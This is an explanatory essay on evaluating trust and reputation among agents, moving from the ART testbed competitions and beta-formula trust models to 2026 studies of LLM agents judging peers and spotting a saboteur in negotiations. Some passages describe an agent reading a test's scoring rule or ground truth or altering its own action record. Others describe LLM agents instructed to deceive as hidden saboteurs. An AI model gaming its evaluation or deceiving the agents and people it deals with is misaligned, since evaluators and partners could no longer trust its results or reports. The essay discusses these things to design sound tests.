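# What earlier agent trust testbeds teach about evaluating reputation among language-model agents

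## Background on trust models, the ART competitions and today's language-model agents

Computational trust is a branch of computer science that studies how a software agent can decide which other agents to rely on. An agent is a program that pursues goals for its owner, chooses its own actions and deals with agents that belong to other people. An agent that hires a stranger, or buys information from one, takes a risk because it learns how the stranger behaves only after it has committed itself. To address this, researchers developed trust models, procedures that use past experience and other agents' reports to estimate how a partner will behave. Between 2004 and 2008 they also built a shared simulation, the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed, and ran competitions on it to find out which trust models work best. Agents that run on large language models now face the same problem.

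### Experience and reputation

The field usually takes its definition of trust from the sociologist Diego Gambetta. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (Yu, 2016) adopts this definition, in which trust is the subjective probability with which A expects B to perform an action on which A's welfare depends. Such an estimate is worth having only when A needs B and cannot foresee what B will do. Passwords and digital signatures are no substitute, because they establish who B is but not whether B will do the job properly.

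Trust in this sense is specific to a task. In Yu's example, Alice may trust Bob to repair her computer but not her car. It also transfers poorly from one person to another. If David vouches for Bob, Alice learns something only if David is a good judge of others, and he can be reliable himself without being one. Researchers call a witness's ability to judge others "credibility".

Agent A has two sources of evidence about agent B. Direct experience is A's own record of past dealings with B, and reputation is what other agents report about B. Yu, like many others, instead uses "reputation" for the estimate that combines both sources. The narrower sense is more useful for designing tests, because an agent that learned from its own dealings and one that listened to others may make the same choice for different reasons.

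Direct experience is the more reliable source, but it accumulates slowly. Yu describes a scheme by Mui and Mohtashemi that calculates how many dealings A needs before it can do without reports. For an error of at most ε with confidence θ, the number is

N = (1 / 2ε²) × ln(2 / (1 − θ)).

With an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 95 per cent, N is 185. Few buyers will deal with one seller 185 times before making up their minds, and each dealing exposes the buyer to loss. The calculation also assumes that the seller never changes its behaviour.

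Barber and Kim, whose experiments Yu summarises, found that direct experience served an agent best over the long term, while reports from other agents gave an accurate picture sooner. Their experiments left out biased reports, however, which are the main problem with reputation. Most trust models therefore combine the two sources, with a weight γ on direct experience and 1 − γ on reports. Many authors set γ to 0.5. Mui and Mohtashemi start it at zero and raise it with each dealing until it reaches one at the Nth dealing.

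Reports about a trader can be badly misleading, as a case from eBay's early years shows. Three men tried to sell a fake painting for US$135,805, and the buyer grew suspicious just before paying. Two of the sellers had good ratings, which they had earned partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) use this case to illustrate that a good reputation is an asset its owner can use up in one large fraud. They also note an easier trick, now known as re-entry or whitewashing, in which a dishonest trader drops a name with a bad record and starts again under a new one.

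### From a record to an estimate

Jøsang and Ismail also supplied one of the earliest and most widely used formulas for turning a record into a number. Let p be the count of good outcomes with a partner and n the count of bad ones. The estimated probability that the next outcome will be good is

(p + 1) / (p + n + 2).

A partner with seven good outcomes and one bad one scores (7 + 1) / (7 + 1 + 2) = 0.8, while the plain share of good outcomes is 0.875. The added 1 and 2 move the score towards 0.5, the score of a partner with no recorded outcomes. This effect shrinks as evidence accumulates, so seventy good outcomes and ten bad ones, the same proportion, give 0.87.

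The formula is the mean of a beta distribution, a curve over values from 0 to 1 that shows how plausible each rate of good behaviour is, given the record so far. The curve is flat when there is no record and narrows as outcomes accumulate, but the mean alone does not show how narrow it is. Yu takes an example from Wang and Singh in which one agent has seen two successes in two dealings and another has seen fifty in a hundred. The formula gives 0.75 for the first and 0.5 for the second, but the second estimate is much more certain because it is based on more dealings.

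A half-satisfactory deal can add 0.5 to each count. Because partners may change their behaviour, the agent can also give old outcomes less weight by multiplying its counts by a factor below 1 before it adds each new result. With a factor of 0.9, an outcome from ten dealings ago carries about a third of its original weight.

The same formula works for reputation. If several agents report on B, A can add up their counts and apply the formula to the totals. Jøsang and Ismail require the reports to be independent, so that no experience is counted twice. They also give a rule for discounting a report according to A's record with the reporter. Suppose A has had eight good dealings and no bad ones with a reporter, who reports seven good dealings and one bad one with B. The rule shrinks the reported counts to about 3.1 and 0.4, which lowers the estimate for B from 0.8 to 0.74. If A has no record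 with the reporter, the rule shrinks the counts to zero and the estimate stays at 0.5.

Once A has trust estimates, it still has to choose a partner, decide whether a report is worth its price and perhaps set terms for the deal. The part of an agent that uses the estimates to make these choices is its decision mechanism. The most common mechanism is greedy, which means it always picks the partner with the highest estimate. Others set aside some dealings to try out partners the agent knows little about. Researchers long gave decision mechanisms much less attention than trust estimation. Yu's table of papers from three large artificial-intelligence conferences between 2002 and 2012 lists more than sixty on how to estimate trustworthiness and two on how to act on the estimate.

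Carbo and Molina-Lopez (2010), in *An extension of a fuzzy reputation agent trust model (AFRAS)*, adapted their published trust model for an agent in the ART competition. AFRAS did little more than update beliefs about other agents. To compete, they had to add rules for when to ask for a report, when to answer another agent's request and how much to spend on the answer. They call these rules a "trust strategy". Because an agent's earnings depend on both the strategy and the trust model, a high score does not by itself show that the trust model is good.

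### Why researchers wanted a shared testbed

By 2004 there were many trust models and no agreed way to compare them. A typical author built a simulation with honest and dishonest agents, picked a measure of success and ran the new model against a few older ones. This favours the new model even when the author acts in good faith, because the test uses the attacks the author thought of while designing the model. Yu's own thesis, for example, introduces a model named ACT, tests it in a simulation that the thesis also introduces, and reports that ACT outperformed competing models.

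Results of that kind can be fragile. In *An Experimental Testbed for Evaluation of Trust and Reputation Systems*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) observed that designers had often evaluated their systems with methods they devised themselves. Kerr and Cohen had recently shown that they could easily defeat several noteworthy systems, which exposed the limits of the original evaluations.

Some researchers have used real data from eBay or the review site Epinions instead of their own simulations. Such data have two drawbacks. The users' behaviour is already fixed, so nobody can vary the attack and run the market again. The data also tend to lack ground truth, meaning the real quality of a partner or a piece of work, against which a tester could score an estimate. In a simulation, the tester sets the ground truth. According to Yu, over 80 per cent of the trust papers at those three conferences relied on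 simulations.

A testbed is a shared simulation with fixed rules and measures, so researchers can compare trust models in the same setting instead of each choosing their own. *A specification of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed* (Fullam, Klos and colleagues, 2005) describes a testbed that researchers could use either to enter agents in a competition or to run their own repeatable experiments with parameters they chose.

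Agents already competed against each other before the ART testbed, most famously in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. In *A Demonstration of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) Testbed*, Fullam, Klos and colleagues objected that an entrant could do well in that game by using game theory, with hardly any modelling of trust. They wanted a game in which an agent's success would depend on which agents it believed.

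### One turn of the ART game

The setting is a market for art appraisals. Each competing agent is an appraiser, and a program called the simulation engine controls everyone and everything else. Paintings come from ten artistic eras. At the start, the engine gives each appraiser a level of expertise in each era, which the other appraisers cannot see. The appraisers do not know in advance how many turns the game will last.

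A turn begins when the engine sends clients with paintings to each appraiser. A client pays a fixed fee, 100 units of money in the competitions. An appraiser that knows little about the era of a painting can seek help from its competitors, and two kinds of help are for sale:

- A reputation value costs 1. It is one appraiser's statement of how expert another appraiser is in a given era.
- An opinion costs 10. It is an estimate of what the painting is worth. Before paying, the buyer can ask the seller how certain it is, and the seller answers with a number between zero and one.

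The seller may lie in either trade and may also lie about its certainty. It also decides how much to spend on producing an opinion, so it can keep the fee and deliver careless work.

The appraiser next gives the engine a weight for each opinion, including its own, and the engine computes the final appraisal as a weighted average. Appraisers then learn the true values, so they can see how far off each opinion was and revise their estimates of the sellers. The engine compares the appraisers' accuracy and gives the more accurate ones a larger share of clients, and therefore more paintings and fees, in the next turn. When the game ends, the appraiser with the largest bank balance wins.

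Expertise matters a great deal in this market, as the formula for errors shows. Teacy, Huynh and colleagues, in *The ART of IAM*, an account of the agent that won in 2006, set it out. The engine draws each honest opinion at random around the true value v, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of

v × (s + 0.5 / C),

where C is the money spent on the opinion and s reflects the appraiser's expertise in that era. The team took s to run from 0.1 for a strong appraiser to 1 for a weak one. With 10 units of money, the strong appraiser gets its typical error down to 15 per cent of the painting's value. The weak one, for the same money, is still off by 105 per cent. It cannot spend its way out of ignorance, so it needs other appraisers' opinions and some idea of whose to believe.

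The trust model of the winning agent, IAM, calculated how probable errors as large as a seller's recent ones would be if the seller were honest but as inaccurate as the rules allowed. If the probability was very low, the model treated the seller as a liar and discarded its opinions. It estimated the spread of the remaining sellers' errors from past turns and weighted each opinion by the inverse of the squared spread. An opinion from a seller with a typical error of 15 per cent thus counted four times as much as one from a seller with a typical error of 30 per cent. A separate strategy component decided how much to spend and on whom.

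The initiative dates from 2004. In July 2005 its members presented the specification and a prototype in Utrecht at AAMAS, the main conference on autonomous agents, and they planned to release the software that November. Competitions followed at the next three AAMAS conferences, in Hakodate in 2006, Honolulu in 2007 and Estoril in 2008. Seventeen agents entered the 2006 competition. The organisers adjusted the rules over time. For example, the separate question about certainty took its final form in 2008.

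Despite the competitions, researchers continued to build their own simulations for the conditions that interested them. Yu judged that ART mainly suits models that deal with biased reports, which is only one of the problems in the field. Fullam and colleagues had conceded something similar in the demonstration paper, which listed the reliance on a single domain among the testbed's limitations. They accepted this limitation because nobody can compare models tested on different problems.

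### What is different about language-model agents

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, uses tools and keeps records over many steps. Such agents have begun to deal with strangers. *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents* (Biometric Update, early 2026) describes ERC-8004, a blockchain standard with public registries where agents can look one another up and read feedback from earlier clients before choosing which agent to use. Other systems handle prices and payments.

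An LLM agent faces the same basic decision as an ART appraiser, but the two differ in ways that affect testing. The most visible difference is how they communicate. ART appraisers could send only single values between zero and one. AFRAS takes opinions as input in the form of fuzzy sets, which are ranges with soft edges, so Carbo and Molina-Lopez had to convert each value into a very narrow fuzzy set. LLM agents communicate in free text. A report about a partner can contain reasons, excuses, flattery or a vague warning, as well as instructions meant to influence whichever agent reads it. To check whether a report was accurate, a tester must first decide what rating the text amounts to, for example when it is a paragraph of lukewarm praise.

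The trust model is also harder to find in an LLM agent. In IAM it was a separate component with its own equations, so a researcher could replace the lie detector, run the game again and measure the difference. An LLM agent usually has no such component. The same model reads the reports and picks the partner, and any weighing of evidence happens inside it. A tester can ask the agent for a rating, but that rating may not be the one that drives its choice. If a developer gives the agent a beta formula as a tool, the test has to establish whether the agent follows the result.

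LLM agents with different names and owners may also run on the same underlying model, and they may then misjudge the same partner in the same way. In an ART competition, each researcher controlled one agent, and a flaw in one team's trust model was confined to that team's agent. Shared errors undermine the independence that Jøsang and Ismail required for adding reports together. If ten reporters each have one good experience, the beta estimate is 11/12, or about 0.92. If all ten have in effect repeated a single judgement, the estimate should be only 2/3. How much the judgements of real agents overlap has to be measured, and it probably varies from task to task.

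The last difference is that an LLM agent may be able to analyse the test by itself while the test is under way. The ART engine carried every message between appraisers, made the payments and computed the final appraisals, and an entrant took part by answering the engine's requests. People could still study the engine beforehand, and the IAM team analysed the testbed software and the rules before choosing the ranges in its trust model. An LLM agent works inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions and records its actions. If those tools include file access or a command line, the agent may be able to read the scoring rule, look up the ground truth or change the record of what it did.

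## Deciding what to measure: judgement of others, choice of partners, or conduct as a partner

The ART competitions judged each agent only by its final bank balance. As Jelenc, Hermoso and colleagues report in *Decision making matters* (2013), the organisers pointed out that the most successful entrants had put little effort into their trust models and more into deciding how to invest their earnings.

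### Three abilities in one score

To earn money, an appraiser had to judge how expert and honest the others were, decide whom to ask, and answer their requests. Skill in answering could make up for poor judgement. Because accuracy brought clients, an appraiser could also gain by selling bad opinions that made its rivals less accurate. An appraiser that judged others poorly could therefore still finish with a respectable balance if it was good at fooling them.

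A tester can separate these abilities by running three scenarios instead of one:

- For judgement, every agent receives the same record of past dealings and the same reports, and states how good it thinks each of the others is. Nobody buys or sells anything.
- For choice, the agent buys from sellers whose behaviour the tester has fixed. It receives no requests, so it cannot profit by misleading anyone.
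- For conduct, the agent only sells. Simulated buyers ask it for opinions, and the tester compares its answers with what it knew.

The choice scenario depends partly on judgement, so its score is hard to interpret without the judgement score. Someone who sends an agent to buy services cares mainly about the choice score, while a marketplace operator cares mainly about the conduct score.

### Scoring judgement and choice in the Alpha testbed

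Jelenc and colleagues built the Alpha testbed, a simulation that scores judgement and choice separately. One agent, Alpha, uses the trust model under test. The testbed simulates all the others and gives each a capability, a number from 0 to 1 for the true quality of its service. Alpha never sees these numbers. When Alpha deals with an agent, the testbed draws the outcome at random from a bell curve around that agent's capability. The testbed produces the other agents' opinions in a similar way, and a script turns some of those opinions into lies.

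A trust model that has no decision mechanism goes through the following steps in each turn:

1. The testbed gives the model the other agents' opinions.
2. The testbed picks a partner for Alpha and tells the model how the deal went.
3. The model updates its estimates of all the agents and hands them in.
4. The testbed scores the estimates.

If the model has a decision mechanism, it picks the partner itself, and the testbed scores both the choice and the estimates. In another version, the model also decides whom to ask for opinions, and the testbed counts each request against the model.

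Letting the testbed pick the partners ensures that every model learns from the same evidence. If models pick their own partners, their experiences soon differ, and one that gives better estimates may reason better or may just have met more informative partners.

Trust models express trust in different forms, some as numbers and others as words such as "good" and "very good". The accuracy score therefore uses only the order in which a model places the agents. The testbed takes each pair of agents and checks whether the model trusts the more capable one more. If there are n agents, and the model has C pairs in the right order and D pairs in the wrong order, then

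accuracy = 1/2 + (C − D) / (n × (n − 1)).

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a fully reversed one scores 0. A tie counts towards neither C nor D, so a model that trusts everyone equally scores 0.5.

In the paper's example, three agents have capabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and a trust model rates them "average", "bad" and "good". The model correctly ranks the third agent above the other two but reverses the order of the first two. C is therefore 2 and D is 1, and the accuracy is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

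Jelenc and colleagues call the score for choice of partners "utility". It is the total capability of the partners Alpha picked, divided by the total if Alpha had picked the most capable agent every time. If Alpha deals once with each of the three agents, its utility is (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9) / (3 × 0.9), which the paper gives as 0.55.

Improving the ranking score can lower the utility score, because an agent learns which partners are bad partly by dealing with them. In a longer example from the paper, Alpha tries five agents once each, from worst to best, and then stays with the best. Its ranking is perfect after the fifth deal, but its utility is only about 0.5. By the eighth deal, its utility has risen to about 0.7.

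Ranking accuracy also ignores the size of the differences between scores. A model that gives the best agent 0.51 and the worst 0.49 can still get full marks. This does little harm when the only task is to pick one seller from a list. But an agent that must decide whether to deal at all, or how much to pay in advance, needs to know how likely the deal is to go well. A test for such an agent should also compare its predicted probabilities with what happens.

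### How the decision mechanism changes the ranking

Jelenc and colleagues used the testbed to test whether the choice of decision mechanism affects which trust model performs best. They compared five models: the Beta Reputation System of Jøsang and Ismail; Travos, which uses the same kind of formula but counts each outcome only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory; EigenTrust, which comes from file-sharing networks; a model by Abdul-Rahman and Hailes with four verbal grades; and a model by Bin Yu, Singh and Sycara that halves a witness's credibility when its report proves wrong.

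The simulated market had 100 agents with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each run lasted 500 turns. More capable agents were more likely to give honest opinions. Each model ran 30 times with the greedy mechanism and 30 times with a proportional one, which picks agents at random with probability proportional to the trust placed in them. Three of the models need cut-offs to sort outcomes into grades, and the table gives their results with the middle setting. The numbers in brackets are the models' ranks by utility.

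| Trust model | Accuracy, greedy | Utility, greedy | Accuracy, proportional | Utility, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Singh and Sycara | 0.91 | 0.95 (1) | 0.96 | 0.65 (3) |
| Abdul-Rahman and Hailes | 0.77 | 0.87 (2) | 0.81 | 0.67 (2) |
| Beta Reputation System | 0.68 | 0.79 (3) | 0.92 | 0.56 (5) |
| Travos | 0.55 | 0.78 (4) | 0.87 | 0.60 (4) |
| EigenTrust | 0.62 | 0.58 (5) | 0.72 | 0.71 (1) |

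When the mechanism changes, EigenTrust moves from last place to first and the Beta Reputation System falls from third to last. The correlation between the two utility rankings is −0.2, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. This figure is rough because there are only five models, but a tester who had tried only one mechanism would have recommended a different model depending on which mechanism it was.

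The odd results come from how the models score agents. EigenTrust gives a score of zero to any agent with more bad outcomes than good ones. The proportional mechanism then almost never picks an agent from the worse half of the market, which keeps utility up. But EigenTrust cannot rank the agents within that half, so its accuracy is low. The Beta Reputation System ranks the agents well, but its estimates bunch around 0.5, so the proportional mechanism picks the best agents only slightly more often than the worst. Its utility is 0.56, little better than the roughly 0.5 that random picking would achieve in this market.

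The most extreme case is Travos with a strict cut-off, which counts an outcome as satisfactory only if it reaches 0.75. With greedy choice it had the highest utility in the experiment, 0.96, but an accuracy of only 0.54. It could identify the very best agents but was close to guessing about the rest. That is enough for high utility as long as the best agents stay in the market and have time for another client.

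Jelenc and colleagues chose this single scenario as a minimal example, and it does not settle which of the five models is best. They did not publish results for the protocol in which the testbed picks the partners, so even the accuracy figures come from runs in which each model picked its own partners and received different evidence. The Beta Reputation System's accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.92 without any change to its formula, because the proportional mechanism led it to interact with more agents. That is a good reason to give every model the same history, but rankings from such a test might still change from one history to another.

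Owners deploy whole agents, which is a reasonable objection to measuring judgement, choice and conduct separately. Jelenc and colleagues accept that a trust model with its own decision mechanism should be tested together with that mechanism. An LLM agent nearly always comes as a whole. But if it picks bad partners, its developer still needs to know whether it misjudged them or judged them correctly and then ignored that judgement, because the remedies differ. Studies from 2026 suggest that both failures happen.

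### How well language models judge others

*LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested only judgement of others. Models read a trust graph, which lists who trusts whom and how much, and answered questions about it without having to choose a partner or face the consequences of that choice.

Some of the questions concerned small artificial networks. One type asked how far A should trust C if A trusts B and B trusts C. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 5 per cent of these right when it saw only the question, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. It got all of them right when the prompt also supplied principles from the literature on trust. Wang and colleagues had defined the correct answer as the lowest rating along the chain, which is one of several conventions. A model that assumed trust weakens at every step would often have been marked wrong. High scores on this task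 therefore show mainly that a model can apply a rule it has been given.

Other questions came from five real networks, including the product-review site Epinions and two sites where people traded Bitcoin. The models saw the part of the network around two users and three solved examples, then had to predict how one user had rated the other. On Epinions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.881 out of 1, equalling the best specialised program, which had learned from over half a million ratings. On Advogato, a network of software developers, the best language model scored 0.673 and the best specialised program scored 0.744.

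The Bitcoin networks are closer to the problem a buyer faces, and the results on them were much weaker. On one, 93.7 per cent of the ratings were positive, so a program that always answered "trust" would usually be right. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving trust and distrust equal weight, so a constant answer scores 0.5. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.594 and the best specialised program 0.607. Neither was much good at picking out the few distrusted traders, which is what a buyer would most want.

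These tests also treat the rating that one user gave another as the correct answer, though it may differ from how the rated user went on to behave. A model could predict every rating correctly and still recommend well-rated cheats, such as the sellers of the fake painting on eBay. In the Alpha testbed, by contrast, the correct answer is the agent's real capability.

Judgement scores were also sensitive to the prompt. On the Bitcoin network with 93.7 per cent positive ratings, reversing 30 per cent of the ratings shown to DeepSeek-V3 lowered its score by about 11 points. Putting false answers into the three solved examples in the prompt lowered it by about 36 points. A comparison between models therefore needs the same examples and wording for each.

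In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge other agents by their track record. The model under test sees how four peers answered five earlier multiple-choice questions. It names the most trustworthy peer before it sees a new question and the peers' answers to it. In the harder version, all four peers run on the same underlying model. One always answers correctly, and the other three always answer incorrectly.

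A model guessing at random would name the reliable peer 25 per cent of the time. The five models that Zhou and colleagues checked named it in 82 to 100 per cent of cases on questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, three larger models (DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash) did so in 85 to 92.5 per cent of cases, and two small models, Qwen 3-4B and Qwen 3-8B, in only 40 to 52.5 per cent. Small differences between the larger models on GPQA mean little, because the test had only 40 questions and each one changes the result by 2.5 percentage points.

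The drop on harder questions suggests that the test is a flawed measure of judgement. The history gives each peer's answers but not which ones were right, so a model has to know at least some of the answers itself to spot the reliable peer. The score therefore mixes judgement of others with knowledge of science. To measure judgement alone, a tester should include the outcomes in the history, as the Alpha testbed does.

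### From good judgement to good decisions

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the models used what they had learned about their peers. They had the peer with the good record give a wrong answer and a peer with a bad record give the right one. A model that relies on the record should then do worse, while a model that ignores it should do about as well as before.

GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash were almost equally good at naming the reliable peer on MMLU-Pro, at 98.9 and 97.8 per cent when they saw only the peers' answers. But when each had first written a free-form summary of the peers' records, the reversal lowered Gemini's accuracy from 96.7 to 46.7 per cent and GPT-5-mini's only from 85.6 to 81.1. Gemini had scored 85.6 per cent on these questions without any peers, so it was accepting wrong answers from a trusted peer on questions it would usually have got right. A test of judgement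 alone would therefore miss a large difference in risk between the two models.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly whether agents act on their judgements of others. Five LLM agents negotiated a series of 20 projects. Each project had five open issues with four options each, and a deal needed four of the five votes. Every agent had private preferences and a private minimum for accepting a deal. One agent secretly wanted the talks to fail and had to hide this behind plausible objections. Every project had at least one deal that met the minimums of all four honest agents, so they could always have passed a deal without the saboteur.

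After each negotiation the agents rated one another from 0 to 1. The transcript did not carry over to the next project, so the ratings were the only thing an agent kept from earlier talks. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of producing them:

- In the beta method, the language model counted each partner's good and bad actions, and a program applied a version of the beta formula.
- In the rubric method, the model scored each partner on five measures, such as how often its vote had been the one that sank a proposal, and chose how to weight them.
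- In the free-form method, the model chose its own criteria.

Sarker and colleagues counted a success whenever an honest agent rated the saboteur below everyone else, which would happen a quarter of the time by chance. In their main setting, every method had reached a success rate of at least 82.5 per cent by the fifth project. The best method depended on the model. Over the whole series, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash did best with free-form ratings, at about 98 per cent, and worst with the rubric, at 74 to 77 per cent. xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast did best with the rubric and worst with free-form ratings. The beta method, a formula from 2002, came second for both models, at 89.5 to 95.4 per cent, so it was the safest choice for a tester who did not know which method would suit a model.

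Good ratings alone did not lead to more deals. Agents that saw their ratings but had no instructions for using them did not reach agreement significantly more often than agents that kept no ratings. Because the saboteur would vote no, a single refusal by an honest agent was enough to block a deal. Some agents rejected acceptable proposals from partners they trusted because they hoped for better terms. Others expected the saboteur to refuse and concluded that the deal would fail anyway.

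Sarker and colleagues call the loss the trust-agreement gap. It is the difference between the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its ratings under any instructions and the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can try every set of instructions, but any set that raises the agreement rate gives a lower bound on the gap. To get such a bound, they took the ratings that agents had formed without instructions and gave them to agents instructed in how to use them. The table shows the share of projects that ended in agreement for Grok-4.1-Fast, in a version with one hard bargainer among the four honest agents.

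| Rating method | No instructions | Same ratings, with instructions | New ratings, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

With the beta method, giving the agents instructions while keeping their ratings the same raised the share of projects that ended in agreement by 30.5 percentage points. Letting the agents form new ratings under those instructions made no clear further difference. In this case, the original ratings already contained enough information about the agents' partners, but the agents had not been acting on it.

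The instructions might have helped by themselves, so Sarker and colleagues also tested them with meaningless ratings. Agents without ratings agreed in 45.5 per cent of projects. With the instructions, they agreed in 49.0 per cent when everyone was rated 0.5 and in 55.5 per cent when ratings were random. Real free-form ratings raised agreement to 68.5 per cent, 13 points more than random ones. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the ratings themselves contributed to the increase.

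The evidence for the gap is firm only for this model in this version. In the main setting, which had two hard bargainers, Grok gained 3.5 to 8 points in the same comparison, which could be due to chance. The instructions made no clear difference to Gemini in either version. Gemini may already have been using its ratings well, or it may have needed different instructions.

The study also shows that a measure of outcomes can mislead. GPT-5.4-Mini, run without step-by-step reasoning, reached agreement in 99.5 per cent of projects, but its rate of invalid agreements, in which an agent accepted less than its own minimum, was 67.8 per cent. Two other models agreed so often without ratings that trust could hardly improve their results, and Sarker and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. Before using such a measure, a tester should check that agents without trust information don't succeed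 nearly every time or do so by accepting bad deals.

### Conduct as a partner

The studies so far provide little evidence about how an agent treats others. In the Alpha testbed, the simulated agents never ask Alpha for anything. In most of the negotiations, all five agents ran on the same language model, so a model's success at spotting the saboteur depended partly on how well that same model could hide when it was the saboteur.

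Sarker and colleagues separated skill at judging from skill at deceiving by testing one model's agents against another model's saboteur. In the main setting, with free-form ratings and instructions, Grok agents identified a Grok saboteur 89.2 per cent of the time. They did 9.5 points better against a Gemini saboteur, which matched the result for Gemini agents facing the same opponent. Grok had looked like the weaker judge largely because it faced the better deceiver. The ART score mixes the two skills in the same way, and a tester can detect this only by having each model face several different partners.

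Detection rates like these measure how well a model deceives when instructed to, but not whether it would cheat without being told. To test that, a tester would give the agent an ordinary selling task in which careless or dishonest work earns more, and let it choose how to act. The tester would then measure how often the agent's claims matched what it knew, whether its work was as good as promised, and whether either changed when the buyer could not check.

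### A procedure, and an objection to it

For judgement and choice, the evidence supports a fixed order of steps:

1. Write several histories of dealings with partners whose real quality the tester knows. Include the outcomes, and give every model the same histories in the same words.
2. Before the model sees the next task, ask it to rank the partners. Allow ties, and ask how likely a deal with each partner is to go well.
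3. Score the ranking with the accuracy formula.
4. Let the model pick a partner, and work out its utility. Also work out the utility it would have had by picking the partner at the top of its own ranking.

Suppose the partners' capabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 again. One agent ranks them perfectly but hires the middle one, perhaps because that partner's advertisement was more persuasive. Its accuracy is 1, but its utility is 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56. Following its own ranking would have given it a utility of 1. A second agent ranks the two weaker partners in the wrong order but hires the best one, so its accuracy is 2/3 and its utility is 1. The second agent looks better until the best partner becomes unavailable. It then hires the partner with a capability of 0.1 instead of the one with 0.5, and its utility for that deal is 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2.

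The comparison in the last step works best for a single final choice. Over a long series of deals, an agent may have good reason to try a partner it does not rank first, because it can learn from the result.

The main objection to this procedure is that asking the question in step 2 may change what happens in step 4. A formula such as the beta system gives the same estimates whether or not anyone reads them. But when a language model writes down a ranking, the ranking becomes part of the text it works from, and the model may then act consistently with a judgement it would not otherwise have formed.

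Zhou and colleagues first gave two small models their peers' history and a new question together, then had the models assess the peers from the history alone before seeing the question. With no extra training, accuracy on a set of programming questions rose from 50.0 to 75.7 per cent for one model and from 37.8 to 63.5 per cent for the other. Part of the gain may have come from replacing the long history with a short summary. Even so, a test that includes this assessment step may overrate an agent that will work without it.

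The form of the question also matters. On MMLU-Pro, reversing the peers' roles lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score by 40 points after it had written a free-form summary of their records, but by only 10 after it had named the most trustworthy peer. On GPQA, the loss was smaller after the summary (7.5 points) than after the naming question (20 points), so a tester cannot simply correct for the effect. The negotiation study suggests a smaller influence. When Grok's hard bargainers saw their own ratings without instructions, they rejected acceptable proposals about as often as agents that had never rated anyone.

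Unlike a person, an LLM agent can be copied. After the agent has read the history, the tester saves its state, asks a copy the ranking question and discards the copy. The original then chooses a partner without having seen the question. Because language models usually involve some randomness, the tester should question several copies and check how closely their rankings agree.

Copying does not prove that the agent bases its choice on its stated ranking. The tester can check this by swapping two partners' records in the history and seeing whether the ranking and the choice change together. If only the ranking changes, something else is driving the choice, such as a partner's name or its place in the list.

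Some agents are hard to copy because they keep notes in outside services or have already sent messages to others. The tester can ask these agents for a ranking in a random half of the runs and compare their choices in the two halves. If the choices differ, only the runs without the ranking request show how the agents would behave in ordinary use.

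## Building a setting in which reputation matters

Researchers built the ART testbed to compare models of trust and reputation, but IAM, the University of Southampton agent that won the first competition in 2006, never asked for a reputation value and relied entirely on its own dealings with the other appraisers. Southampton's team won again in 2007 (University of Southampton, *IAM agent repeats trust success in ART competition*, 2007). The five finalists of 2006 exchanged very little reputation information, so their games tested how well agents learned from experience but hardly tested how they handled reports from others.

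### Why the finalists made so little use of reputation

There was little trade in reputation in the 2006 final. One finalist, Neil, put 1.16 per cent of its spending into reputation values. This was about 160 units of money per game, while the average finalist took in about 125,000. The other four finalists bought none.

Teacy and colleagues explain that buying reports made little sense with so few agents. Each game in the final had five appraisers and lasted 60 turns. Every appraiser could afford to deal with all the others every turn. Over the ten games, IAM received 10,601 opinions from one rival, Sabatini, or about 18 per turn. At that rate, IAM would pass the 185 dealings in Mui and Mohtashemi's formula within eleven turns, although these opinions covered ten eras.

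Dishonest appraisers were also easy to catch. The team calculated that an honest but inexpert seller's mean squared error, relative to the painting's value, could not exceed 2.25. The opinions Frost sent to IAM had a mean squared error above 140,000, and Joey's exceeded 1.3 million. A buyer that learns the true value every turn can detect errors this large without a witness's warning.

The reputation values were hard to interpret. The rules required a number between 0 and 1 but did not define what it measured. IAM reported 1 minus the seller's typical error divided by 1.5, so a seller with a typical error of 30 per cent got 0.8. Another honest appraiser might have squared the error and the 1.5 before dividing, which would give the same seller 0.96. IAM also sent random numbers to any agent it had identified as a cheat, and the buyer could not directly tell that they were random. Even an accurate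 value could mislead, because a seller could work more carefully for some clients than for others.

The appraisers could also get the same information for free by asking sellers how certain they were. IAM answered honestly, using a formula that gave about 0.93 for an era it knew very well and 0.25 for one it hardly knew. Once a buyer had learned from a few dealings that a seller was honest, it could use these answers to identify the eras the seller knew. A reputation value offered similar information, but it cost 1 unit of money and came from a competitor that might be lying.

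The organisers increased the number of agents to 20 for 2007, but an appraiser could still get to know that many by dealing with them. The increase also did not address the undefined values or the free statements of certainty.

Teacy and colleagues concluded that reputation is most valuable where direct experience is harder to get and everyone knows what a report means. A designer applying this would raise the price of an opinion or limit how often the same two agents can deal with each other. The rules would define what a reputation value means, for example the seller's expected percentage error. The designer would also have to remove the certainty statement or charge for it, since otherwise agents could keep using it instead of reputation.

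### The cost of finding out for oneself

A hypothetical example using ART's prices shows when reports become worth buying. An opinion costs 10 and a report costs 1. If a buyer needs three opinions from a provider to judge it, trying all n providers costs 30n.

The buyer could instead buy five reports on each provider and try only the two with the best reports, which costs 5n + 60. It also needs to know which witnesses to believe, so it buys another 100 reports and compares them with its own experience, which brings the total to 5n + 160.

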